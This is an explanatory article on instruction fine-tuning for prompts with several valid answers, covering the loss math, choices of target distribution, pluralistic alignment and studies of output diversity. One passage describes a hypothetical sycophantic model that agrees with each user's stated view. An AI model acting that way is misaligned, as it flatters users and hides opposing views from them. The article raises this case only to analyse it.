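# Training language models on instructions that have several valid responses

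## What instruction fine-tuning learns from one answer per prompt

A large language model is a neural network that generates text one small piece at a time. In instruction fine-tuning, developers train the model on requests paired with responses, so that it answers a request instead of just continuing the text. Many requests, such as those for a joke, a way to spend a Saturday, or a program that does a given task, have more than one good response. Most instruction datasets contain only one response to each request. Whether a model trained on such data reproduces the range of acceptable answers or settles on one depends on the training objective and how developers gathered the data.

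### The output distribution

The pieces of text are tokens, which are words or parts of words. Given the text so far, the network computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) gives an example with a vocabulary of four words. After "So long and thanks for", the next word is "all" with probability 0.44, "the" with 0.33, "your" with 0.15 and "that" with 0.08. To generate text, a program picks one token at random according to these probabilities, appends it, and runs the network again on the longer text.

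The probability of a whole response $y$ to a prompt $x$ is the product of its tokens' probabilities, each computed from the prompt and the tokens before it:

$$p(y\mid x)=\prod_t p(y_t\mid x, y_{<t})$$

These probabilities for every possible response make up the model's output distribution for that prompt. Each query draws one sample from this distribution, and a thousand queries give a reasonable estimate of it.

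Users often see less varied outputs than the model's distribution would produce, because a program can sharpen the distribution before sampling. One way is to divide the scores by a "temperature" below 1. In the toy example, a temperature of 0.5 raises the probability of "all" from 0.44 to 0.59, and a temperature of 0.1 raises it to 0.95. Greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable token, produces the same string every time. Fine-tuning acts on the distribution at temperature 1, before any of these adjustments.

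### Instruction data

After pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a language model learns to predict text from the web, the model tends to continue a question rather than answer it. For example, the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes how such a model may follow "What is the capital of France?" with the same question about Germany and Italy. Instruction fine-tuning corrects this by training the model on prompts paired with responses that show how to answer them. Special markers separate the user's words from the assistant's.

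*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper on OpenAI's InstructGPT, describes an early and influential fine-tuning set of about 13,000 prompts with responses written by hired contractors. One illustrative prompt in the paper is for a short story in which a bear goes to the beach and befriends a seal. Of the customer prompts that the paper sorted by type, 45.6% were for free generation of text and 11.2% were for brainstorming, so more than half were of types that probably allow many good responses.

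The same textbook describes a shift from datasets of roughly 10,000 examples, written mainly by people, to datasets of around a million, written mostly by models. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reports 2.1 million examples in the fine-tuning data for Olmo 3, an openly documented family of models. Of these, 302,406 come from WildChat, a collection of chatbot conversations. In the previous year's draft of their book, Jurafsky and Martin (2025) list four ways of making such data: having people write the pairs, converting older language-processing datasets with templates, prompting a model with annotation guidelines, and using a language model to help at every stage. All four usually yield one response per prompt.

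### The loss on a single recorded answer

Single-target fine-tuning is supervised training on one recorded response per prompt. The program feeds the network the prompt and the recorded response together. At each position in the response it reads off the probability that the network gave to the recorded token, and takes the negative logarithm. The network always sees the recorded tokens up to that point, whatever it would have generated itself. In the conventional version, as Chatterjee, Bhatia and colleagues (2025), in *On the Effect of Instruction Tuning Loss on Generalization*, set it out, tokens of the prompt contribute nothing. The sum over the response is

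$$-\sum_t \log p(y_t\mid x,y_{<t}) = -\log p(y\mid x)$$

With natural logarithms, the loss is 1.39 when the recorded response has probability 0.25, 0.11 when it has probability 0.9, and zero when it has probability 1. So for a prompt that appears once, the loss is lowest when the recorded response has probability 1 and every other response, good or bad, has probability 0.

Xie, Ban and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Supervised Fine-Tuning Through Target Distribution Design*, write the loss as a comparison with a "one-hot" target $Q$, which puts probability 1 on the recorded token and 0 on the rest. The gradient for each token's score is then $p-Q$, where $p$ is the token's current probability. A training step raises the recorded token's score in proportion to $1-p$ and lowers every other token's score in proportion to that token's $p$. The formula doesn't distinguish good alternatives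 from nonsense, and it usually lowers the scores of good alternatives more because the model gives them more probability.

### The same loss over a population

Suppose a prompt asks for a weekend activity, and in a large population 50% of people would answer A (go for a hike), 30% B (visit a museum) and 20% C (cook for friends). These three answers form the valid set. Answer D, a lecture that took place last Tuesday, is invalid. Each letter covers every wording of one suggestion, so its probability is the sum of the probabilities of those wordings. If the aim is to match this population, the target distribution $q$ over A, B, C and D is 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.

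Now let a thousand people answer independently, and train on all thousand answers. About 500 record A, 300 record B and 200 record C, so the average loss is close to

$$-0.5\log p(A)-0.3\log p(B)-0.2\log p(C)$$

A model that always answers A no longer does well here, because the loss on B and C grows without limit as their probabilities approach zero. The average loss reaches its minimum of 1.03 at exactly $p=q$. Putting 0.9 on A and 0.05 on each of B and C gives an average loss of 1.55.

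The model settles at a probability of 0.5 for A because the gradient updates cancel on average at that point. A is the recorded answer in half the draws, and those updates raise its score by 0.5 times the step size, while the other half lower it by the same amount. At probability 0.9, the updates from draws with A raise its score by only 0.1 times the step size and the rest lower it by 0.9 times the step size, so A's probability falls back toward 0.5.

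A one-hot target can represent a single random draw from a population of responses, and over many draws the targets average out to the population's distribution. Xie and colleagues read the one-hot target as an implicit assumption that every recorded token is the uniquely correct one, which is fair for a single pair but too strong for the objective as a whole. Sorensen (2025), in *Pluralistic Alignment*, a Stanford guest lecture, describes the pretraining objective as exactly distributional learning, and instruction fine-tuning uses the same loss. If single-target fine-tuning loses the spread of responses, the loss formula alone does not explain why.

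### Measuring spread and mismatch

Five quantities recur in work on this problem. Two describe how spread out a single distribution is.

- **Entropy**, $H(p)=-\sum p\log p$, is 0 when one answer has all the probability and grows as the answers even out. For the target it is 1.03. Its exponential, 2.8, is an effective number of equally likely answers. Wu and Farnia (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Capture the Diversity in their Training Data?*, report their measurements in that form.
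- **Collision probability**, $\sum p^2$, is the chance that two independent samples agree. For the target it is 0.25 + 0.09 + 0.04 = 0.38. An evaluator can estimate it by sampling pairs of responses, without listing every possible answer. Its negative logarithm is the order-2 entropy. Wu and Farnia use a version of this that counts similar outputs as partial matches.

The other three compare the model $p$ with the target $q$.

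- **Forward KL divergence**, $\sum q\log(q/p)$, averages over the target. It becomes large when the model gives little probability to an answer that the target contains. The average loss above equals $H(q)$ plus this divergence, and since training cannot change $H(q)$, lowering the loss means lowering forward KL.
- **Reverse KL divergence**, $\sum p\log(p/q)$, averages over the model's own outputs. It penalises probability on answers that the target lacks, and is fairly lenient about omissions.
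- **Total variation distance** is half the sum of the absolute differences, from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for disjoint ones.

Here is how they behave on five possible models.

| Probabilities of A, B, C, D | Entropy | Collision | Forward KL | Reverse KL | Total variation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50, 0.30, 0.20, 0 | 1.03 | 0.38 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.33, 0.33, 0.33, 0 | 1.10 | 0.33 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.17 |
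| 0.90, 0.05, 0.05, 0 | 0.39 | 0.82 | 0.52 | 0.37 | 0.40 |
| 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 1 | infinite | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| 0.40, 0.24, 0.16, 0.20 | 1.32 | 0.28 | 0.22 | infinite | 0.20 |

In the last two rows, the model that always answers A has infinite forward KL and moderate reverse KL, while the model that gives a fifth of its probability to the invalid answer D has moderate forward KL and infinite reverse KL. The model that includes D also has the highest entropy and the lowest collision probability in the table, so measures of spread alone cannot distinguish variety from error.

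### Where real data departs from the ideal

The population result requires independent draws from the intended population, enough draws (or enough similar prompts to substitute for them), a network flexible enough to represent the target, and training that stops before the network memorises its examples. Ordinary instruction data makes all four conditions hard to meet.

Using one writer per prompt would do no harm here if developers picked each writer independently and at random from the people they wanted to represent, but they seldom do. The InstructGPT paper describes about 40 contractors who had passed a screening test, worked from detailed written instructions and asked questions in a shared chat room. Most were English speakers in the United States or Southeast Asia. Aya, a much broader volunteer project, gathered 204,000 prompt-answer pairs from 3,000 speakers of 65 languages, but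 the median language had 15 annotators, and Sindhi had only one active annotator.

When a model writes the responses, they follow the model's distribution of answers rather than the population's. *Olmo 3* (2025) replaced completions from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in its data with completions from GPT-4.1. This presumably improved the answers, and it also gave the responses to many prompts a single style. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) went further, adding system prompts (standing instructions placed before the conversation) to steer responses toward a desired tone, style and format.

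Keeping only the "best" answer distorts the target more than any of this. For each prompt, Meta typically sampled 10 to 30 outputs and kept the one scored highest by a reward model, a network trained to predict human preferences. Smaller projects do much the same. *IndustryLLM* (2026) generates four candidates and keeps the top scorer, and *RubricHub* (2026) keeps the highest-scoring response if its score is above a threshold.

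In the running example, if four candidates are drawn from the population and the scorer slightly but consistently prefers A to B and B to C, A goes into the dataset whenever at least one of the four is A. This happens 93.75% of the time. B goes in 6.1% of the time and C 0.16%. With ten candidates, A's share rises to 99.9%. These shares depend on how consistent the scorer's preference is, not how large it is, so a noisier scorer would exclude B and C less often.

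Filters are useful because they keep out answers like D. The final choice of one candidate discards the variety among acceptable answers. For example, when several programs pass all the tests for a coding problem, the pipeline in *SimCT* (2026) keeps the shortest.

No training method can recover a 50/30/20 split from a single answer to the weekend prompt. A sample of five independent answers will not include C about a third of the time, and a sample of ten will not include it about 11% of the time. With a hundred answers, the observed share of A still has a standard error of five percentage points. Wu and Farnia point out that many datasets lack repeated human outputs for the same input, so it is usually infeasible to estimate even the entropy for each prompt.

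A model can still learn how answers vary by pooling similar prompts. If one person answers "What should I do on Saturday?" and another answers "Give me an idea for my day off", a network that treats the two prompts alike can learn a range of answers from both. Data cleaning works against this. OpenAI's team removed prompts that shared a long common prefix with another, and Meta's removed dialogues too similar to ones it had already kept. Both steps reduced repetition but also removed some information about how answers vary.

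A softmax output can represent almost any distribution over the next token, so a model rarely lacks the capacity to fit the valid responses to a single prompt. But it uses the same weights for every prompt. The Olmo 3 mix includes 227,579 tool-use examples and 186,345 on Python algorithms, where many positions allow only one correct token. Training on these may make the model more certain on prompts with several valid responses. Fine-tuning also tends to stop before the training loss reaches its minimum, which Klypa and Cherednichenko (2026) attribute in *Diversity in Large Language Models under Supervised Fine-Tuning* to the limited number of updates and noise in optimisation. The model's distribution before fine-tuning therefore still affects the result.

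Once a flexible network has seen each pair several times, it can use the exact wording of a prompt to recall the one recorded answer. The training loss then drops below 1.03, the value it would have if the model's probabilities reflected the real uncertainty about which valid answer was recorded. Repeated passes over the data, known as epochs, are normal practice. Chatterjee and colleagues used five epochs on LIMA (1,000 pairs), two on Alpaca-Cleaned (52,000 pairs) and one on a 150,000-pair sample of Tülu-v2. *WildTrace* (2026) trains for two epochs on the Olmo 3 instruction data. Klypa and Cherednichenko warn that on small datasets the loss narrows the model to the few responses it has seen, and in their experiments outputs were narrower after fine-tuning.

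OpenAI trained InstructGPT's supervised models for 16 epochs, although their loss on held-out examples began to worsen after the first. The team continued because reward-model scores and human preference ratings kept improving. The held-out loss is the entropy of the demonstrators' answers, which is fixed, plus the forward KL divergence between their distribution and the model's. The later epochs therefore moved the model away from the demonstrators' distribution, while raters liked its responses more. Both can happen because someone who judges responses one at a time cannot notice that other good answers have become rare.

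## Deciding which spread of answers the model should learn

The 50/30/20 split for the weekend prompt suits a developer who wants the model's answers to match a population's. Someone building a brainstorming tool, or an assistant for one household, might want a different split of the same three answers. The developer has to decide on the split before choosing a training method.

### Five targets for the weekend prompt

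| Target | Result for A (hike), B (museum), C (cook for friends) | What the developer must supply |
|---|---|---|
| Population frequencies | 0.50, 0.30, 0.20 | A named population and a sample of its answers |
| Equal probability | 0.33 each | The valid set, and a rule for when two answers count as the same |
| Probability proportional to quality | 0.40, 0.35, 0.25 if the scores are 8, 7 and 5 | A score for every answer |
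| One response that lists the options | Nearly 1 on "You could hike, visit a museum or cook for friends" | The valid set |
| An answer conditional on a perspective | Mostly B for a user who wants something cultural | The perspective, and evidence of what follows from it |

Equal probability slightly reduces the average number of samples needed to see all three answers, from 6.7 under the population frequencies to 5.5. The gap grows when an answer is rare, since one with a frequency of 1% takes 100 samples on average to appear. The weakness of equal probability is that it depends on how the developer counts answers. Listing "hike in the hills" and "hike by the sea" separately raises hiking's share from a third to a half. Similarly, Wu and Bodhwani (2026) point out in their survey, *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, that splitting a viewpoint in two can increase its influence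 even when nobody's opinion has changed.

Quality-based targets depend on the scale of the scores. *SkillFlow* (2026), a paper on coordinating AI agents, gives the simplest formula, $R(y)/Z$, where $R(y)$ is the score of answer $y$ and $Z$ is the sum of all the scores. If the invalid answer D (last Tuesday's lecture) scores 0, its probability is 0. But if the developer adds 10 points to every score, D's probability rises to 0.17, even though the ranking of the answers and the gaps between their scores stay the same.

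*FlowRL* (2025), a method for training models to reason, instead weights each answer by $e^{\beta R(y)}$ times its probability under a reference model. Adding a constant to the scores then has no effect, but the developer has to choose $\beta$. If the reference model gives all four answers equal probability, $\beta=1$ gives A 71% and D almost nothing, while $\beta=0.1$ gives A 32% and D 15%. Scores alone may therefore not exclude invalid answers.

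A model that answers by listing all three options puts nearly all its probability on one text. This would look like mode collapse on measures of spread across samples, even though every user sees all three options.

### Overton, steerable and distributional pluralism

Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024) introduced the standard vocabulary in *Position: A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*. They call an answer correct if someone can conclusively verify it, or if the overwhelming majority of people across backgrounds would agree with it. An answer is reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if "significant swaths of the population would agree" with it. Developers may add restrictions, for example on safety. The set of reasonable answers to a prompt $x$ is the Overton window $W(x)$, named after the political term for the range of ideas the public considers acceptable.

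A model $M$ is Overton-pluralistic if it presents the whole window, $M(x)=W(x)$. It is steerably pluralistic if, given an attribute $a$ such as a culture or a school of thought, its response $M(x,a)$ faithfully reflects $a$. It is distributionally pluralistic with respect to a population $G$ if it is as likely as $G$ to give each response:

$$p_M(y\mid x)=p_G(y\mid x)$$

So the list of options is an Overton target, the conditional answer is a steerable one, and the 50/30/20 split is a distributional one. Equal and quality-based probabilities match none of the definitions for a single response, but enough samples from either would form an Overton-pluralistic set, since the Overton definition also applies to sets of responses. *Spectrum Tuning* (Sorensen, Newman and colleagues, 2025) treats covering the valid outputs as a separate goal, useful when someone wants many stories or hypotheses to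 choose from. The outputs don't need to appear at particular frequencies to meet this goal.

### Validity and popularity

Choosing a target distribution means deciding which answers get any probability and how much each of them gets. Suppose a survey on the weekend prompt returns 45% A, 27% B, 18% C and 10% D, where D is the lecture, which has already happened but whose date some people misremember. A model that copies these frequencies recommends a past event one time in ten. Removing D and rescaling the rest gives 50% A, 30% B and 20% C. Sorensen and colleagues suggested something similar in 2024. They warned that a distributional model will often repeat harmful opinions if they are common, and suggested that a window of reasonable answers might limit this.

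Under their definition of "reasonable", an answer can still be valid because it is popular. *Hidden Consensus* (Chua, Lee and colleagues, 2026) separates validity from popularity more sharply. One of its examples is the year of Malaysia's independence. The Federation of Malaya became independent in 1957, and Malaya, Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore formed Malaysia in 1963. Both years are defensible answers, and neither is wrong just because fewer people give it.

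### Preference-validity compression

In Chua and colleagues' notation, $u_i(x,y)$ is 1 if evaluator $i$ finds response $y$ acceptable for prompt $x$, and 0 otherwise. An evaluator may accept several responses. The acceptance rate over $n$ evaluators is

$$A(x,y)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_i u_i(x,y)$$

and a single-winner objective keeps one response $y^*$ with the highest rate. The plural-valid set $V(x)$ contains every response that is acceptable under a legitimate cultural, historical, linguistic, regional or normative frame, whatever its rank. Preference-validity compression is the replacement of $V(x)$ by $y^*$.

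Their proposition is that a single-winner majority objective cannot preserve all of $V(x)$ if it has more than one member, because the objective returns one response and so omits at least one other valid response. This is true almost by definition, and it applies to any pipeline that keeps only the highest-scoring candidate. It applies less directly to a reward model, which can give two responses equally high scores. A low score from a reward model is still ambiguous, because a response that a third of evaluators accept may be wrong or may be right for a third of the people.

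To see how often this matters, the researchers asked 20 Malaysians to judge responses to 107 prompts based on local online discussions. Each prompt had three responses from different models, and three participants marked each response as acceptable or not. On 85 prompts (79%), at least two responses had majority support. Choosing one winner per prompt made position A look dominant, with 57 wins to B's 36 and C's 14, even though B received the most acceptances overall. Tie-breaking may explain some of A's lead, because 44 prompts had no unique top response.

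Chua and colleagues consider 79% a likely lower bound, since some prompts on regional or ethnic issues may have gone to people outside the relevant group. But the figure mostly reflects how readily people accepted responses, and gives little evidence that they agreed on which ones to accept. Participants accepted 625 of 963 responses (65%). If they had accepted responses at random at that rate, about 80% of prompts would still have had two or more responses with majority support.

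Participants accepted more than one response in 70% of their judgements, which a forced choice would have hidden. Their written reasons show some thought. For example, on the question of whether a private company should use Malay, participants accepted a losing response because it explained the tension between national language identity and business practice.

### When disagreement reflects no settled preference

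Some disagreement comes from people who have no real view. *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) draws on sixty years of survey research to sort annotators' responses into four types.

A non-attitude is an answer from someone with no opinion. In PRISM, a dataset of people's ratings of chatbot responses, one annotator scored the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on three occasions. The recommended treatment is to exclude such ratings or give them less weight. A constructed preference is a view someone forms on the spot from whatever the question brings to mind. Another annotator gave 87 and then 54 to the same neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model, perhaps because it seemed balanced one time and evasive the other. Such ratings contain some information, and better question design can improve them.

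Measurement artifacts come from the task itself. An annotator may misread the response, or one annotator may take "helpful" to mean informative while another takes it to mean emotionally supportive. The remedy is to fix the question or screen the annotators. Genuine preferences tend to be stable over time and across equivalent wordings, and to predict what people do. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend pluralistic methods for these responses. Repeating and rewording questions helps to identify non-attitudes and constructed preferences, but it doesn't detect an annotator who always reads "helpful" in an unusual way.

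The researchers examined 44 cases in PRISM where one person's scores for identical content differed by at least 15 points. They classified 25 as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, 4 as artifacts and 1 as a genuine but unsettled preference. Because they selected these cases for inconsistency, the shares do not describe annotations in general. The classification also relied on their judgement of whether the content gave anyone a basis for a preference. In PluriHarms, a dataset of harm ratings, removing the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. The researchers acknowledge that it is still an open question whether such filtering produces better reward models.

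Non-attitudes push measured frequencies toward an even split. Suppose a fifth of the people who answer the weekend prompt have no preference and pick A, B or C at random. A measured split of 50/30/20 then corresponds to about 54/29/17 among people who do have a preference, so C looks more popular than it is, though it is still a valid answer. Consistency checks need care with prompts like this one, because someone who says "hike" in May and "museum" in June may want different things on different weekends. That variation belongs in the target.

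### Whose answers count

A distributional target must be based on some population, and a general-purpose assistant has no obvious one. *Socially Grounded Agentic AI* (Ratto, Moturu and Silver, 2026) mentions global users, local communities, domain experts and historically marginalised groups as possibilities. It also notes that existing opinion can reflect inequality and that it changes over time. The paper treats whom to include and how to weight them as a policy choice that statistics alone cannot settle.

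Matching the whole population can also hide large errors about groups within it. Suppose half the people answering the weekend prompt are under 40 and split 80/10/10 between A, B and C, while the older half split 20/50/30. The average is 50/30/20. A model that swaps the two groups' answers still matches this average exactly, but its total variation distance within each group is 0.6. Wu and Bodhwani construct a similar case with two options. Using smaller groups would expose such errors, but each group would have fewer respondents, making the estimates noisier.

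People also disagree about who should make these choices. *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects* (Steingrüber and Baum, 2025) compares leaving decisions about a model's norms to the people it affects with leaving them to ethics experts. Affected people may know their own interests better. And because nobody can prove which norms are correct, a fair procedure may give a decision legitimacy that theory cannot. However, people sometimes vote against their interests.

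Condorcet's jury theorem is one argument for large electorates. If voters judge independently and each is more likely to be right than wrong, the majority becomes almost certain to be right as the group grows. But real voters rarely meet those conditions, and advocates of expert panels could use the same theorem. Steingrüber and Baum lean toward combining expert judgement with public participation, with institutional safeguards.

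Law has long let public opinion inform its standards of reasonableness without determining them. *The Generative Reasonable Person* (2025) describes how these standards stay close to ordinary people's opinions, partly so that the public can understand and trust the law. The same approach works for training targets. Public opinion serves as evidence about which answers are valid, and a separate, stated decision sets how often the model should give each one.

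### Moral and factual questions

Divided opinion is common on survey questions. *Demographic Pluralism* (2026) examines GlobalOpinionQA, a collection of survey questions with answers by country, and finds that in 56.8% of question-country pairs, no answer receives more than 60% of responses. This finding does not settle whether a model should reproduce those divisions.

Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position: Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws*, argue that a model often should not learn to match the spread of answers people give. They point out that public misconceptions about matters such as global poverty are systematic, and that roughly 30% of adults worldwide believe a proper upbringing requires physical punishment. They propose minimum standards of competence, accuracy, honesty and lawfulness that apply however popular an answer is. Within those standards, they would let a model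 follow local conventions, such as language and date formats, and have it present the range of reasonable views on trade-offs, such as economic growth against conservation.

Defenders of aggregation reply that norms from a democratic process have a legitimacy that a developer's principles lack. Kazeev and Phan answer that a legitimate process can still produce bad norms, and that in practice "aggregate preference" means the preferences of the people the annotation budget happened to cover. Their argument is strong for factual questions, where accuracy can be tested externally, but weaker for moral ones. Physical punishment of children at home is lawful in more than 130 jurisdictions, so a test of lawfulness does not exclude it. Excluding it requires both evidence of harm and a judgement about how much that harm matters, which people disagree about.

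Developers can choose responses by how much people approve of them, rather than by how common each answer is. In *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026) define a response as neutral if the two sides approve of it as equally as possible and no other response would please one side more without pleasing the other less. The relative size of the sides doesn't matter. They asked 7,434 Americans to rate responses on 20 divisive issues. Responses with a short paragraph from each side's perspective received similar approval from both sides, with an average gap below 5%. Their approval was less than 10% lower than that of responses that took the rater's own side.

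The researchers chose questions of value, such as whether to support carbon taxes, and avoided factual ones, such as whether the climate is changing. Giving equal space to two sides of a settled factual question would be false balance under the classification in *The Table of Media Bias Elements* (2026). *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) trains reward models to match the spread of human preferences, but it too accepts limits, acknowledging that on highly contested issues a neutral answer, or sometimes a refusal, is often safer than mirroring the population.

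A model should learn to match how often people give each answer when the task is to reproduce those frequencies. For example, a model simulating survey respondents should reproduce their misconceptions in proportion to how common they are, but it should not do this when answering a factual question.

### What a single user sees

A user sees one answer at a time, and the model writes it in response to whatever that user has said. Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and Jirotka (2026), in *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair*, object that the usual definitions of pluralism evaluate a set of responses that no user ever encounters. If $v$ is the view a user expresses, the overall distribution is an average over users:

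$$p(y\mid x)=\sum_v p(v)\,p(y\mid x,v)$$

Suppose half of users favour a carbon tax and half oppose it, and the model agrees with each of them, a behaviour known as sycophancy. Its answers split 50/50 overall and match the population exactly, but nobody hears a view other than their own.

The objection has less force against a response that sets out several views, at least until the user pushes back and the model changes its answer to agree. Some adaptation to the user is appropriate. Someone who says they dislike museums, for example, should get fewer museum suggestions. The developer therefore needs to specify how the target changes with what the user says. Personal tastes and circumstances should change a recommendation, but an opinion on a contested issue should not remove the opposing case. Vishwarupe and colleagues regard the definitions over response sets as necessary but not sufficient.

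### Sorting prompts

*Task-Dependent Evaluation of LLM Output Homogenization* (Jain, Lanchantin et al., 2025) divides prompts into eight categories according to what would make two responses meaningfully different. In a small study, 22 annotators gave closely matching judgements whether they used the categories or relied on their own sense of "different" (a correlation of 0.90). The study did not test which spread of answers users would prefer, so the choice of target in the following procedure rests on the arguments above.

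1. Decide what makes a response invalid, such as falsehood, danger or failure to do what the user asked. Give invalid responses zero probability however popular they are.
2. If the prompt has one verifiable answer, train toward that answer. There is only one right number of divisors of 196, though the method of finding it can vary.
3. If the prompt itself calls for a distribution, use that distribution. A roll of a die needs one sixth for each face, and a simulated survey needs the frequencies of a named population.
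4. If the user gives a perspective or personal circumstances, restrict the target to answers that fit them, and continue.
5. If the prompt asks about a contested question of values, train toward one response that presents the reasonable views. For an encyclopedic question, such as why Isaac Newton is famous, keep the facts fixed and let the emphasis vary.
6. For the remaining prompts, such as requests for a riddle, a gift idea or the name of any Spanish-speaking country, train toward a spread over the valid set.

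With the weekend prompt, the developer usually reaches the last step and has to choose the probabilities. Population frequencies make sense if an answer's popularity is a good guide to whether the next user will like it. Equal probabilities would be more useful for a brainstorming tool, whose users have probably already thought of going for a hike.

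## Whether ordinary fine-tuning loses the spread

Once a developer has chosen a target distribution, the next step is to check how close ordinary fine-tuning already comes to it, because a new training objective takes effort, can make answers worse, and will not help if variety is lost at another stage. Most studies find that chat models give less varied outputs than the models they were trained from. But the size of the loss depends on what researchers count as variety, and with the right data, fine-tuning can bring a model's variety closer to that of a human population.

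### Evidence that outputs become narrower

Stories are a good test because almost any premise allows many good ones. In *Mind the Gap*, Peeperkorn, Kouwenhoven and colleagues (2025) took 53 premises from a Reddit writing forum, with 50 human-written stories for each. They compared the base and instruct versions of five open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters (Gemma 2, Llama 3.1, Mistral, OLMo and OLMo 2). The base versions had only been pretrained, while the instruct versions had also been trained to follow instructions. Each version wrote 50 stories per premise.

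For all five models, the instruct version's stories were less varied in wording and meaning (p < 0.001). The researchers also represented each story as a point in a space where similar texts lie close together. A larger share of the instruct models' stories fell within the region that human stories occupy, but the instruct models' stories covered a smaller share of the human stories. The instruct models therefore wrote human-like stories more reliably, but left out more of the kinds of story that people write.

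To keep the base models on task, every prompt included the first 20 tokens of a human story, with a different story for each of the 50 samples. The different openings probably inflate the variety of both versions' outputs, but comparing the versions is still informative because both received the same openings.

In *Spectrum Tuning*, Sorensen, Newman and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about instruction-tuned models. But these models have usually gone through several kinds of training. OLMo's developers publish a checkpoint after each stage, which let Peeperkorn and colleagues measure the effect of each one separately. Supervised fine-tuning reduced variety somewhat. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected responses, reduced it much more, and the final reinforcement learning stage had little effect.

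Some narrowing happens before any of these stages. For three families of pretrained models, Wu and Farnia took prefixes of three to five tokens and compared the next two to four tokens in each family's training text with the models' own continuations. Their measure is the entropy of the prefix-continuation pairs minus the entropy of the prefixes, so it doesn't require many continuations of the same prefix. The table gives the results as effective numbers of distinguishable continuations.

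| Model | Training text | Sampling at temperature 1 | Greedy decoding |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo | 338.6 | 297.3 | 218.9 |
| Pythia | 262.6 | 241.8 | 176.4 |
| GPT-Neo | 260.0 | 238.5 | 179.4 |

Even at temperature 1, the models' continuations were 8% to 12% less varied than the training text. The gap was smaller with longer prefixes. For OLMo's 64-token continuations, it fell from 34 with an 8-token prefix to 21 with a 32-token prefix. Instructions are often longer than 32 tokens, so the gap for them may be smaller still.

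Wu and Farnia's remedy reweights the model's outputs and leaves the model unchanged. They generate ten continuations for each prefix, start with equal weights, and adjust them to raise the entropy, with a penalty for moving far from the original distribution. The total weight of each prefix stays fixed. This raised the effective number by only 3% to 4% in all three families (for OLMo, from 366.4 to 376.8, in a set-up not comparable with the table). Reweighting cannot add an answer missing from the ten candidates. It could also raise the weight of an invalid answer, although in a small check the researchers found that the extra entropy came from reducing the weight of the most common valid continuations.

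*Are You Sure You're Sure?* (Proskurina, Kumar and Komolafe, 2026) compared base and instruct versions of Qwen2.5-7B, Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B on three multiple-choice benchmarks, where a narrower spread of answers could be an improvement. The entropy of the answer probabilities was lower for the instruct version in all nine comparisons. For Qwen on MMLU, a test of academic and professional knowledge, it fell from 0.430 to 0.131 on a scale from 0 to 1, while accuracy stayed at about 72%. The average gap between the probability the model assigned to its chosen answer and its accuracy grew from 4.4 to 21.3 percentage points. The gap also grew in the other eight comparisons, so the probabilities became a poorer guide to accuracy. When the researchers instead asked the models to state their confidence as a number, the gap shrank in six of the nine comparisons.

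The researchers also sampled five explanations for each answer. The wording of the five became more alike in every comparison, and this held when they matched answers and lengths on one benchmark. The share of distinct two-word sequences, a common measure of rich vocabulary, sometimes rose even so. For Mistral on that benchmark, it rose from 0.719 to 0.750 while the difference between explanations fell from 0.833 to 0.745.

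### Why a fitted model can be too narrow or too varied

Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, dispute that supervised fine-tuning is inherently biased toward mode collapse. They use the collision probability $C$, the chance that two independent samples agree, and divide the model's value by the target's:

$$R=\frac{C(q)}{C(p)}$$

The rest of this subsection follows their notation, in which $p$ is the target and $q$ is the model. $R$ is 1 when the model repeats itself as often as the target does, above 1 when the model is too narrow, and below 1 when it is too varied, or over-dispersed.

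If a developer repeated the fine-tuning run many times, with a fresh sample of data each time, the results would differ from run to run. Three steps give the average collision probability.

1. For any quantity that varies, the average of its square equals the square of its average plus its variance. Adding this up over all answers $a$ gives $\mathbb{E}[\sum_a q_a^2]=\sum_a(\mathbb{E}[q_a])^2+\sum_a\mathrm{Var}(q_a)$.
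2. The average model may differ from the target. Call the difference the bias, $b_a=\mathbb{E}[q_a]-p_a$, so that the average model is $p_a+b_a$.
3. Expanding $\sum_a(p_a+b_a)^2$ gives $\sum_a p_a^2+\sum_a b_a^2+2\sum_a p_ab_a$. The term $\sum_a p_a^2$ is the target's own collision probability.

Subtracting the target's collision probability leaves

$$\mathbb{E}[C(q)]-C(p)=\underbrace{\sum_a\mathrm{Var}(q_a)}_{\text{variance}}+\underbrace{\sum_a b_a^2}_{\text{squared bias}}+\underbrace{2\sum_a p_ab_a}_{\text{alignment}}$$

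Variance and squared bias are never negative, so they can only increase repetition. Alignment is positive when the bias favours answers that are common in the target, and negative when the bias moves probability to rare or invalid answers.

The weekend prompt gives an example of each case. Its target probabilities are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 for A, B and C, which give a collision probability of 0.38.

| Fitted models | Variance | Squared bias | Alignment | Average collision | $R$ |
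|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half the runs give 0.7, 0.2, 0.1 and half give 0.3, 0.4, 0.3 | 0.06 | 0 | 0 | 0.44 | 1.16 |
| Every run gives 0.9, 0.05, 0.05 | 0 | 0.245 | 0.19 | 0.815 | 2.14 |
| Every run gives 0.4, 0.24, 0.16, with 0.2 on the invalid answer D | 0 | 0.055 | −0.152 | 0.283 | 0.75 |

In the first row, the output probabilities averaged over runs match the target exactly. Half the runs are slightly too varied, with a collision probability of 0.34, and the other half are too narrow by a larger margin, at 0.54, so the average collision probability is above the target's 0.38. A small dataset can therefore make outputs narrower on average even if it is an unbiased sample and the loss does not favor narrow outputs.

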